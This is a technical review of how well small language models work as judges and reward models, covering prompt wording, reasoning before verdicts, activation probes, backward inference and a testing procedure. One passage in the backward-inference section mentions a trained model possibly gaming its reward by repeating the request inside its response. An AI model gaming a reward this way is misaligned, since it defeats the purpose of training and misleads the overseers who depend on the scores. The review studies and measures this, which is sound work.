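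*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested prompted judges on 16 candidate programs per problem, using unit tests to determine which programs worked. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B both accepted too many faulty programs, even with a strict instruction. The paper's measure of over-acceptance, which is zero for a judge that errs in neither direction, was 0.59 for the smaller judge and 0.38 for the larger one. Some Llama and Mistral judges rejected too many programs with the strict instruction and accepted too many with a lenient one. Changing the wording can therefore reverse a judge's bias, but repeating either prompt would not remove it.

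Adding candidates doesn't always make selection worse within the range people use. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B as judges, both somewhat too large to count as small. Their selections beat a single response by 7.8 points on average with 4 candidates and by 17.2 points with 40. A larger model from the same family as one of the judges graded the results, so it may share some of that judge's preferences. Even with 40 candidates, these judges may still have been below the kind of peak in quality shown in the example above, and a weaker judge could reach its peak with fewer candidates.

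### Selecting more carefully

One remedy is to require a higher score as the number of candidates grows. Rho and Lee raised the threshold for accepting a response from 0.26 with four candidates to 0.75 with 32, and checked for an acceptable response after each batch of 16. This cut false acceptances from 210 to 63. It also cut correct acceptances from 1,539 to 1,053, so the method suits applications that can decline to answer or pass a request to a person.

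*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) proposes another for tasks with a definite final answer, such as mathematics problems. The method draws many random subsets of the n responses, finds the highest-scoring response in each, and returns the answer that wins most often. It beat ordinary best-of-n in 25 of 30 set-ups. In the example above, a user with 64 responses could draw subsets of eight. On average, an acceptable response would win in about 71% of them. If all acceptable responses give the same answer, the method would usually return that answer, even though the judge still gives every polished wrong response a 9.

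## Does reasoning first, or reading the verdict differently, beat a better prompt?

A small judge may be unable to tell good responses from bad ones, or it may detect the difference but lose it when stating a verdict. Written reasoning can help with both problems because it gives the model more computation before it answers. Reading the verdict differently can help only with the second, since it can only recover information the model has already computed.

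Reasoning first or reading the verdict differently can each help more than rewording the prompt. On RewardBench, thinking mode raised the Qwen 3 judges' averages more than any text added to the prompt did. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, nearly doubled a 1.7B judge's score on one set of rubric criteria. But reasoning often lowered accuracy when the judge had an answer key, and a probe needs labelled cases for training.

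### Ten tokens or eight thousand

Laddha and colleagues had 16 judges mark answers to eight sets of questions as correct or incorrect, always with the answer key in the prompt. For a quick verdict, the judge replied with one word, within a limit of 10 tokens. For a reasoned verdict, it explained its reasoning first and had up to 8,192 tokens. Thirteen judges gave both kinds of verdict. The other three always reason first, so they would have used up the 10 tokens before reaching a quick verdict.

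The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three mathematics sets and three general ones. The general sets test picking the most likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag), identifying the person or thing a sentence refers to (WinoGrande), and answering questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Judge | Mathematics, quick | Mathematics, reasoned | General, quick | General, reasoned |
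|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6 | 86.7 | 62.6 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0 | 67.0 | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.3 | 89.2 | 62.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3 | 91.9 | 80.9 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6 | 88.3 | 79.6 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.5 | 86.0 | 58.6 | 66.5 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 95.6 | 95.1 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6 | 94.1 | 74.8 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9 | 94.4 | 58.7 | 80.5 |
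| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 92.0 | 83.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 93.6 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 95.9 | 93.3 | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4 | 93.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 |

Quick verdicts were more accurate on mathematics for 8 of the 13 judges, and reasoned verdicts were more accurate on general questions for 8 of the 13. Laddha and colleagues conclude that which works better depends on the task, not the judge's capability, but their results suggest that the judge matters too. On mathematics, all seven judges above 3 billion parameters did better with quick verdicts, while five of the six smaller ones did better with reasoning. On general questions, reasoning helped seven of the eight Qwen judges but only one of the five Llama and Phi judges.

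Llama-3.2-1B had the largest overall gain, from 43.15% to 65.53% over all eight sets. But a judge that accepted every answer would still have scored higher, because about 68% of the answers were correct.

Qwen2.5-7B is a clearer case of a judge that can judge more accurately than its quick verdicts suggest. It scored about 96% on mathematics in ten tokens, so it can match an answer to a key. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 85% of the answers were correct, but its quick verdicts were right 60.8% of the time, so it must have wrongly rejected at least 24% of all the answers. Matching a letter is no harder than matching a number. With reasoning, its accuracy on ARC-Easy rose to 85.9%.

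Qwen3-4B's quick verdicts also seem to have failed for some reason other than lack of ability. On WinoGrande, reasoning raised its accuracy from 71.43% to 94.55%, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B had reached 85.87% in ten tokens. Laddha and colleagues also tried six system prompts that gave the judge a role, such as a strict reviewer or a lenient teacher. All six raised Qwen3-4B's quick accuracy over the eight sets, from 87.56% to between 88.35% and 89.74%, while reasoning raised it only to 87.81%. Since both strict and lenient roles helped, the content of the role probably didn't cause the improvement.

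Such roles are risky with other judges. The lenient role lowered Llama-3.1-8B's quick accuracy from 86.79% to 76.59%. The strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's reasoned accuracy from 87.61% to 75.70%, while its quick accuracy fell by less than two points.

Reasoning first can lower a judge's accuracy on mathematics because the judge starts to follow the argument it is supposed to check. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school problems, fell from 96.01% to 85.50% when it reasoned first. Laddha and colleagues found that its errors were concentrated on answers with partly correct reasoning and a wrong result, even though both prompts instruct the judge to consider only the final answer. Having judges critique each other's verdicts didn't help either, as three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04% this way, less than one copy reasoning alone.

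Errors in the program that extracted the answers and decided which were correct may hide some differences between judges. On HellaSwag, six judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% with reasoning. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that the questions require, but a judge given the answer key mostly has to compare letters. Errors in the program would better explain why the judges all stopped at about the same score. They would also help explain why the best panel of three judges, deciding by vote, scored only 0.06 points higher than the best single judge.

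Quick verdicts are much cheaper than reasoned ones, though perhaps not by the factor of nearly 800 that Laddha and colleagues estimate. They assume that reasoning uses all 8,192 tokens and that the prompt costs almost nothing. With a 500-token prompt and output tokens priced at four times the rate of input tokens, a reasoned verdict would cost 62 times as much as a quick one if it used all 8,192 tokens, and less than five times as much if it used 500.

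### Why thinking helped more on RewardBench

Thinking raised the average of all three Qwen 3 judges that Jayarao and colleagues tested by about ten points, but here Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B gained less than two points overall from reasoning. The main difference is that the prompts here contain the correct answer. Thinking lets a judge solve more cases itself, which matters a great deal on RewardBench's mathematics and code but very little when the judge is given the answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff likewise found that reasoning effort mattered little for larger judges that had the correct answers.

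The ranking of judges changed when there was no answer key. Phi-4 was the most accurate judge on the eight sets, at 89.55%, but came ninth when the judges rated 80 MT-Bench conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.215 with those of two large models, compared with 0.570 for Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason before it answers. The rating prompt didn't ask for an explanation, so Phi-4 could give a number immediately.

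This isn't strong evidence that reasoning improves ratings in general. On SummEval's human-rated summaries, Phi-4 had the highest correlation, 0.520, compared with 0.479 for Phi-4-Reasoning. The MT-Bench ratings came from two large models, which may share tendencies with the judges that reason. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B had correlations below 0.08 on both tests, so without a key their written scores carried almost no information about quality.

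### Guessing the request from the response

One way around a judge's poor verdicts is never to ask for one. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) score a response by how well a small model can reconstruct the request from it:

1. The model reads only the response and writes the request that most plausibly produced it.
2. A program compares this inferred request with the real one, ignoring capital letters, punctuation and articles.
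3. The score is the F1 of the two texts, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both.
4. If there are several responses, the one with the highest score wins.

The method assumes that if a response strays from the request, the model will infer a different request from it. For example, one request was for "Reasons for and against the use of the atomic bomb in 1945." The method correctly preferred a response that gave both sides to one about how American public opinion had changed, but only by a small margin (0.341 to 0.318).

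The method would probably choose wrongly in the train case. A model might infer "How long does it take?" from the correct response, "1 hour 35 minutes". That shares two words with the real request. The inferred request has 5 words and the real one has 12 without articles, so the score is 4/17, or 0.24. The wrong response repeats both clock times and mentions a trip, so a model might infer "How long is a trip from 9:40 to 11:15?" That shares six words and scores 12/20, or 0.60. Wang and colleagues intend the method for longer responses and recommend a simple text match for very short ones.

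They tested 13 models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters on 1,313 cases from RewardBench 2. The same models also judged with ordinary pointwise, pairwise and listwise prompts, and the pointwise scores ran from 1 to 10. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and random choice would score 25%.

| Subset | Pointwise | Listwise | Pairwise | Backward inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 19.5 | 27.3 | 24.2 | 59.6 |
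| Factuality | 16.4 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 27.9 |
| Precise instruction following | 12.2 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 23.3 |
| Mathematics | 21.2 | 19.1 | 17.5 | 27.2 |
| Average | 17.3 | 21.0 | 19.7 | 34.5 |

Wang and colleagues report this as a 79.6% improvement, a relative figure that looks large partly because the ordinary prompts scored so low. Most of the lead comes from the Focus subset, which tests whether a judge notices off-topic responses. On the other three subsets, backward inference averaged 26.1%, about the same as random choice.

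They left out the ties subset, whose one-word answers give the model too little to infer from. They also left out the safety subset, where the right response to a dangerous request is a refusal, so a method that rewards answering the request would favour the wrong response. Backward inference therefore can't replace a general-purpose judge without a separate safety check.

It also doesn't get better at mathematics as models grow. Across six models with 12 to 32 billion parameters, it averaged 26.3% on the mathematics subset, while pairwise judging averaged 36.1% and reached 59.2% with Gemma 3 27B. A solution with a wrong result often implies the same request as a correct one.

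Backward inference had a small advantage over pointwise scoring as a training reward. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards from Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on five benchmarks. Its average was 64.6 with backward inference and 63.5 with pointwise scores, compared with 62.3 before training. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the averages were 64.9 and 64.1. Repeating the request inside the response would be an obvious way to cheat, but the share of responses containing the whole request fell from 5.3% to 2.3% after training.

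A trained scalar reward model is still much better where one exists. Skywork-Reward-V2 with 0.6 billion parameters scores 79.5% on Focus and 71.6% on mathematics, but its leaderboard gives partial credit for some failures that Wang and colleagues count as errors. Its developers also used 26 million preference pairs, while backward inference needs none.

### Why the ordinary prompts scored below chance

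These averages of 17% to 21% are below the 25% expected from random choice. Wang and colleagues count ties and unusable outputs as errors. Pointwise prompts gave a usable result in 78.6% of cases, listwise prompts in 69.1% and pairwise prompts in 64.5%. A judge that guessed at random whenever it produced a usable result would score 19.7%, 17.3% and 16.1% respectively. The listwise and pairwise judges scored higher than that, so unusable outputs are enough to explain why they fell below 25%.

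The pointwise judges did worse than blind guessing even after this allowance, probably because of ties. Mistral 7B gave usable scores in 97.7% of cases but was right in only 8.5% of those. If a judge gave each of the four responses one of two scores at random, the right response would have the highest score alone only 6.25% of the time. With three equally likely scores, this would rise to 11.1%. Mistral's result falls between the two. If tied responses shared the credit, this random judge would average 25%.

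The limit of 512 output tokens probably caused some of the unusable results, because the prompts asked for an explanation before the verdict. With the listwise prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 42.7% on Focus but 3.2% on mathematics, where explanations tend to be longer. The larger Qwen3-32B still scored only 7.3% on mathematics with the same prompt, while Gemma 3 27B scored 49.3%. Subramanian's 4-billion-parameter judge typically used several times as many tokens when it reasoned. Wang and colleagues don't report how many outputs hit the 512-token limit, so its effect on their results is an inference.

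Wang and colleagues also compared the methods on usable outputs alone. Backward inference averaged 40.2%, listwise judging 34.3%, pairwise judging 32.9% and pointwise judging 26.6%. Without Focus, the averages are 33.2%, 32.2%, 32.0% and 26.6%, in the same order. The methods failed to produce usable outputs on different cases, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that backward inference is much better at spotting off-topic responses and only about as good as listwise or pairwise judging at the rest.

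### Three ways to read the same judge

Usually, the judge writes "Yes" or "No", and a program reads the verdict by looking for that word in the text. This method fails when the judge writes neither word, and it doesn't show how close the decision was.

A second method reads the probabilities of the two words directly. The score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

Suppose a judge gives "Yes" a probability of 3%, "No" 1%, and most of the rest to "The", as the start of a long sentence. The text it writes may contain no usable verdict, but its score is 0.75, the probability of "Yes" divided by the total for "Yes" and "No". Scoring this way requires access to the model's token probabilities but no labelled data. It always gives a result, and ties are rare because the scores are graded.

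A probe doesn't use the model's words at all. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Training on labelled cases sets w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. If a probe works well, the activations contain information about the verdict, whether or not the model can express it in its output.

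Xie and colleagues compared the three readouts on single rubric criteria from two datasets, with GPT-4o's verdicts as labels. For the dataset of general requests, the table gives accuracy weighted by the importance of each criterion. For the dataset of science questions, it gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for satisfied and unsatisfied criteria, so a judge that always outputs Yes can't reach 0.5.

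| Judge | General, text | General, Yes/No probability | General, probe | Science, text | Science, Yes/No probability | Science, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

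On general requests, reading the Yes/No probabilities recovered much of what the written verdicts had lost, and it needed no labels. On science questions, this worked for the 4B and 8B judges but not for the two smaller ones. The probe worked at every size, and the smallest model with a probe beat the largest model without one.

The small judges often erred by being too lenient. In its written verdicts on the science questions, the 1.7B judge wrongly accepted a criterion in 33.7% of all decisions and wrongly rejected one in 4.2%. For example, one response said that stars release energy by fusing hydrogen into helium. The judge accepted a criterion that also required explaining how mass becomes energy, while the probe correctly rejected it.

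If leniency is a shifted threshold, as in the earlier model of label bias, reading the probabilities won't remove it. Xie and colleagues kept the threshold for Yes at 50% but used labelled cases to choose the probe's threshold and layer. Choosing the Yes/No threshold on the same cases might close part of the gap, and would be simpler than using a probe.

The labels alone don't explain the probe's advantage. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on GPT-4o's verdicts, which raised the 1.7B judge's text score on science from 0.443 to 0.708, still well below the probe's 0.835. But they trained the models to write verdicts for a whole rubric and then tested them on one criterion at a time, and this change of format may have lowered the scores.

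### A probe as the reward in training

Xie and colleagues then used the judges to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science questions. In each step, the model wrote four responses to a question, the judge scored them against the rubric, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. GPT-4o graded the final models from 0 to 1 on 100 other questions.

| Judge used for the reward | Final score | 95% interval |
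|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| Qwen3-8B, generated text | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| No training | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |

Every judge produced a large improvement. In a blind comparison, human raters preferred the model trained with the 1.7B probe in 72 of 100 cases and the untrained model in 6. The trained model also answered 38.8% of the science questions in GPQA-Diamond correctly, up from 33.5% before training.

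The evidence that probes train better models than generated verdicts is weak. The best of the four probe runs, which used the 1.7B probe, scored 0.643, and the run with generated verdicts scored 0.594, but their intervals overlap. The four probe runs averaged 0.575, slightly below the generated-verdict run. GPT-4o also supplied both the probes' training labels and the final grades, so the probes may have passed on its preferences to the models they trained. The 8B judge that generated its verdicts was not trained on GPT-4o's labels.

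The time saving is much clearer. By the point of comparison, the 1.7B probe had spent 2.3 hours judging and the 8B text judge 25 hours. Part of this difference comes from the smaller model, but Xie and colleagues didn't train with a 1.7B text judge, which would have separated the effect of model size from that of using a probe. The difference for the whole run was proportionally smaller, at 8 hours 52 minutes with the probe and 11 hours 12 minutes with the text judge, because training involves much more than judging.

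More accurate probes didn't produce better models. The 8B probe had the highest score on the fixed science questions but led to the worst final model. Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of responses from late in training and found that this probe gave nearly the same high reward to all four responses in each. Training compares responses within a group, so the model learns nothing when the rewards are equal. Differences between single training runs could also explain part of the result.

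### What the activations contain

Probes can also predict ratings. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 rate solutions to mathematics and science problems from 1 to 5 on logic, factual accuracy, fluency and two other qualities. They then trained probes to predict these ratings from the activations of four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The probes reached an F1 of about 50% to 60% for predicting the exact rating, and 80% to 90% for only separating ratings of 4 and 5 from lower ones. On most tasks they beat the same models' written ratings by more than 20 points. The five ratings were equally common in the data, so always guessing "low" would give 60% accuracy on the easier task, but an F1 of only 45%. Each rating typically had fewer than 100 examples, so small differences between the probes are unreliable.

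Li and colleagues used the coarse verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B's probes to pick solutions for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B. The results were comparable to those from solutions DeepSeek-V3 picked, and both beat random selection.

Li and colleagues propose that judging requires less capacity than generating text, whereas Wang and colleagues explain their results by arguing that small models generate better than they judge. The two explanations are compatible if "judging" means something different in each, since a small model may be bad at writing a verdict even when its activations contain the information for one. Neither experiment shows that small models can evaluate every kind of response. Ratings of fluency and single rubric criteria often depend on what is visible in the text, but judging a long proof may require steps that a model hasn't computed by the time it finishes reading and can only compute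 by reasoning further.

### The labels that a probe needs

A probe needs labelled cases and access to the model's activations, which most hosted models don't provide. A modest number of labels can be enough. Xie and colleagues' 1.7B probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.767 with 50 science questions (about 750 labelled criteria) and 0.834 with 1,000 questions. The GPT-4o labels for the probe used in training cost about $2.43, though human labels would cost far more.

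Using model-generated labels also limits the probe, because it is trained to reproduce that model's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. On the general requests, a human annotator agreed with 90.9% of GPT-4o's verdicts, weighted by importance. Disagreements were more common on qualities such as clarity and completeness than on firm requirements.

Changing the data also lowers accuracy. When Xie and colleagues added science responses from two other model families, the 1.7B probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741, still far above the 0.394 for generated text. In a separate test, a probe trained on science criteria scored 0.718 on medical criteria, while one trained on medical criteria scored 0.782. A user who changes the subject or the source of the responses therefore needs some new labels, at least to check whether the old probe still works.

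## How should a judge be tested if its score depends on the prompt?

When Jayarao and colleagues gave two Qwen 3 judges the same prompt, the 4B judge beat the 1.7B judge on the Safety category of RewardBench by 12.6 points without a rubric and by 10.9 with one. But the 1.7B judge with the rubric scored 84.46%, and the 4B judge with the baseline prompt scored 84.19%, a difference of four verdicts out of 1,480. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a useful test has to show how much the score would change with another reasonable prompt.

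### Five wordings of one question

A rubric adds information, so we would expect it to change verdicts. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had Claude 3 Opus rephrase each of a set of prompts from established judges four times. For example, with one version the judge decides whether a response is understandable, and with another, whether it is clear and easy to comprehend. Human raters scored pairs of versions on whether they required the same evaluation, and the average was 76 out of 100. Five models then judged with all five wordings in 33 combinations of dataset and judging task, at a temperature close to 0.

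Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance, and here each wording counts as a rater. When the models judged 100 samples five times with an unchanged prompt, kappa was 0.89. Across wordings it was far lower, though the paper reports it as 0.24 in the text and as an average of 0.40 in the table of results by task. The table leaves out the summary-rating tasks, but that can't explain the gap, because the yes-or-no tasks alone average 0.34 in the table and 0.21 in the text. The lower figures may also include disagreement between the five models, since one of the paper's charts combines models and wordings. If so, 0.40 is the better estimate of the effect of wording.

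Fleiss' kappa treats a 7 and an 8 on a ten-point scale as complete disagreement, which makes the rating tasks look less stable than they are. The contrast with 0.89 depends on the low temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, five runs of one unchanged prompt had a kappa of only 0.39, about the same as five different wordings had at a temperature near 0.

People were more stable than the models. Ten annotators rated 650 items with the same set of wordings, and their kappa was 0.80, although this figure also includes differences between people. Subasic and colleagues normalised the human figures to a range of 0 to 1 without explaining how. If they rescaled them from the usual range of −1 to 1, the ordinary kappa would be 0.60, which is still higher than the models' 0.40.

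Rewording can also change which model a judge ranks first. Subasic and colleagues had one judge rank four models under all five wordings, with 100 samples per task. On answers to SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset, GPT-4o ranged from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. On a set of everyday conversations, the order never changed. The paper doesn't report how far apart the models were. With 100 samples, a change in two or three verdicts can reverse the order of two nearly equal models, so the reversals mainly show that close rankings are unreliable.

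### Combining several wordings

Averaging a judge's scores over five prompt wordings seems to improve them. On three datasets with human ratings, scores from the default wording correlated with the human scores at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49, while the averaged scores correlated at 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54. No single wording beat the default by more than 0.02, so the improvement probably comes from errors that differ between wordings and partly cancel. Subasic and colleagues didn't test whether five runs of one wording at a higher temperature would work as well.

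They recommend keeping a score only when more than half of the prompt wordings agree on it, which gave correlations of 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55 on the three datasets. But this rule drops the cases without a majority, which are probably the hardest. When they kept those cases and used their average scores, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52. Compared with averaging the scores for every case, this was better on one dataset and worse on the other two.

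Judging a case with five wordings normally takes five calls. To reduce that number, Subasic and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the default wording's verdict will match the majority, and they use more wordings only when it predicts a mismatch. They estimate that this method needs 1.99 calls per case, about 60% fewer, and recovers 86% of the decisions from full aggregation.

The estimate is too optimistic for rating tasks. It is based on 69% of all cases stopping after one call, but 69% is the share of stable cases that the classifier identifies, and only 44% of cases on these tasks are stable. With the classifier's published error rates, about 39% of cases would stop after one call, and the average would be about 3 calls, a 40% reduction.

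### What carries over to small judges

All five of these models have at least 30 billion parameters or an undisclosed size. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of 25 judges, three of them with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge evaluated every item four times, twice with each of two wordings. Subtracting the agreement between repeats of the same wording from the agreement between different wordings separates the effect of wording from random variation.

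In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the prompt was repeated, and the second is the percentage that stayed the same when it was reworded.

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a statement is true | 99.8 / 88.4 | 91.2 / 85.2 | 93.0 / 88.8 |
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 100.0 / 66.8 | 72.8 / 56.0 | 78.0 / 57.6 |
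| Choose the more relevant passage | 99.2 / 89.6 | 90.8 / 87.0 | 96.0 / 93.2 |
| Choose the better response | 98.1 / 91.1 | 82.7 / 76.9 | 91.2 / 86.9 |

Llama 3 8B gave each summary the same coherence score both times when a prompt was repeated, but a third of its scores changed when the prompt was reworded. Repeating one prompt therefore can't show how much a judge's scores depend on the prompt's wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point.

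Qwen3-8B appears less sensitive to rewording on the same task, but its verdicts already varied on 27% of the summaries when the prompt was unchanged, so there were fewer consistent verdicts for rewording to change. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results from a judge that gives the same verdict less than 90% of the time when a prompt is repeated.

Across the judges that met this standard, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points on coherence and by 3.4 to 5.7 points on the other tasks. Model size did not predict stability within a family. The finding that wording matters, especially for ratings, carries over from larger judges, but the size of the effect has to be measured for each small judge and task.

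### The same accuracy with different errors

A prompt can change many verdicts while barely changing accuracy, because new errors replace old ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten reasoning models an answer-checking test with prompts at several levels of detail. Average accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.8% at every level, but the share of errors that were lenient fell from 81.3% to 52.4%.

The numbers of each kind of error, out of 12,000 verdicts per prompt, are approximate and are calculated from the published percentages and error totals. The last column shows how much the judges' verdicts would overstate the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers.

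| Prompt | Judge accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 2.1 points |
| Four examples | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 1.5 points |
| Long and detailed | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 0.2 points |

The longest prompt produced the most errors but the best estimate of the tested model's accuracy, because the judge wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected. That prompt would suit someone who wants to know how many answers are right, but a prompt with four examples would be slightly better for someone who needs each verdict to be right, for instance to filter training data.

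The choice of judge mattered even more. Gemini 3.7 Flash would have overstated the tested model's accuracy by 5.6 points, while GPT-OSS-120B would have understated it by 0.3 points. Another Gemini model wrote the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured answers from its own model family.

These results are compatible with the instability that Subasic and colleagues found. The reasoning models had an answer key, and most cases were clear. Varying the level of detail changed 2.5% of all verdicts, but 17.5% of those on the 47 questions where the judges disagreed most. Subasic and colleagues also found more agreement on correctness checks (a kappa of 0.47) than on open-ended ratings (0.28). A small judge without an answer key probably has more borderline cases, so its accuracy may depend more on the prompt.

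Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences, using four rating scales and three levels of detail. GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten models for agreement with human ratings in four of the twelve designs, and ninth in two others. Most judges agreed closely with people, so small changes could alter their ranking. A leaderboard based on a single prompt can therefore show differences between judges that another prompt would reverse.

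### Consistent scores that people disagree with

A judge can score consistently across runs and still be inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two local judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each score 300 responses three times, from 0 to 100, with the same rubric. Nine people also rated the responses.

| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
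| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the human score | 23.0 points too high | 9.5 points too high |

The human raters had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, so vague human standards don't explain the disagreement. Tiwari doesn't report the temperature, and a very low one would make almost any judge repeat its scores, so the consistency is less impressive than it looks. All the responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and the judges might do better on responses from a current model.

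The correlation and the average difference measure separate faults. Subtracting 23 points from every Llama-3-8B score would remove its average leniency but leave the correlation at 0.275. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, notes that a judge that is too strict by a constant amount can correlate highly with human graders even though its grades are very different from theirs.

A judge can pass a correlation threshold and still fail a stricter test. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those 36 also met the paper's standard for human-like agreement, which uses Cohen's kappa.

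### Picking the best of seven prompts

People usually try several prompts and keep the one with the highest score. If they report that score, it will tend to be too high.

Suppose seven prompts all have a true accuracy of 75%, and the judge uses each one on 100 test cases. The standard error of each score is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 4.3 points.

If the seven scores vary independently, they will typically be about 69%, 72%, 73%, 75%, 77%, 78% and 81%. Reporting the best one would overstate the accuracy by about 6 points, because the chosen prompt would average 75% on new cases. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this effect, known as the winner's curse, comes from choosing a prompt and evaluating it on the same data.

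For seven equally good prompts, the expected overstatement is about 1.35 standard errors, so it shrinks to about 1.9 points with 1,000 cases. It is also smaller when the prompts tend to fail on the same cases. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 4 points with 100 cases.

A small test set also often fails to identify a better prompt. If one of the seven prompts had a true accuracy of 80% and the others 75%, it would come first in slightly less than half of such tests, assuming independent scores.

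In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models mark 153 undergraduate essays from three universities with 27 prompts each. At one university, the typical error ranged from 5.8 marks for the best combination of model and prompt to 10.9 for the worst. Giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of 7.0.

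These figures come from the same essays used to pick the best and worst combinations, about 50 per university. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper bound and have kept another 611 essays for a later test. The best combination differed between universities, which could reflect their marking conventions, chance, or both.

Picking the best setting in each category carries a similar risk in the Qwen 3 results. On the 358 Chat pairs, repeated judging beat the 4B judge's baseline by about one point. Choosing the best of seven equally good settings could easily produce a lead of that size by chance.

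### A test procedure

The following steps would keep the main sources of error apart.

1. Divide the labelled cases into a development set and a test set. Use the development set to choose the wording, examples, rubric and any threshold, and use the test set only once, at the end. If there are too few cases to divide, choose the prompt on four fifths of them, score it on the remaining fifth, and rotate through all five parts.

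2. Test several wordings and, for few-shot prompts, several draws of examples. Report the average and the range. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that an equivalent template changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases, although it tested only ten questions with closely matched responses. Example draws matter because a judge's leniency depends partly on the verdicts in its examples, as Ahmad and colleagues found.

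3. Repeat at least one prompt without changes, at the temperature planned for actual use. Without this control, a tester can mistake random variation for an effect of wording.

4. Judge every pair in both orders. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark partly because the correct response always came first. A judge that always answered "A" would have looked both perfectly accurate and perfectly stable.

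5. Report invalid outputs, refusals and ties separately from wrong verdicts. In *JudgeSense*, Qwen3-8B gave an unusable output in 11.2% of its attempts to choose the better response. Ties can change the result even more. With separate scores, GPT-5 was right on 75.2% of Landesberg's pairs without a tie, but on only 60.5% when each tie counted as half right.

6. Give chance-corrected agreement beside accuracy, and count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Leniency as a share of errors isn't enough, because 80% of ten errors matters much less than 80% of a thousand.

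7. Compare prompts with a paired test, since they judge the same cases.

8. Test more than one model family before drawing conclusions about small judges in general. Related models may share training data and weaknesses. Rewording clearly exceeded the two-point threshold set by Bellibatlu and colleagues on all four tasks when they counted every judge as independent, but on only two when they grouped judges by developer.

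High raw agreement can be misleading. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that judges with 80% to 85% agreement on MT-Bench had a kappa of only about 0.48. Its explanation for the gap is that chance agreement is one third, but that would give a kappa between 0.70 and 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement between 62% and 71%. Publishing the full table of human and judge verdicts would let readers check such figures.

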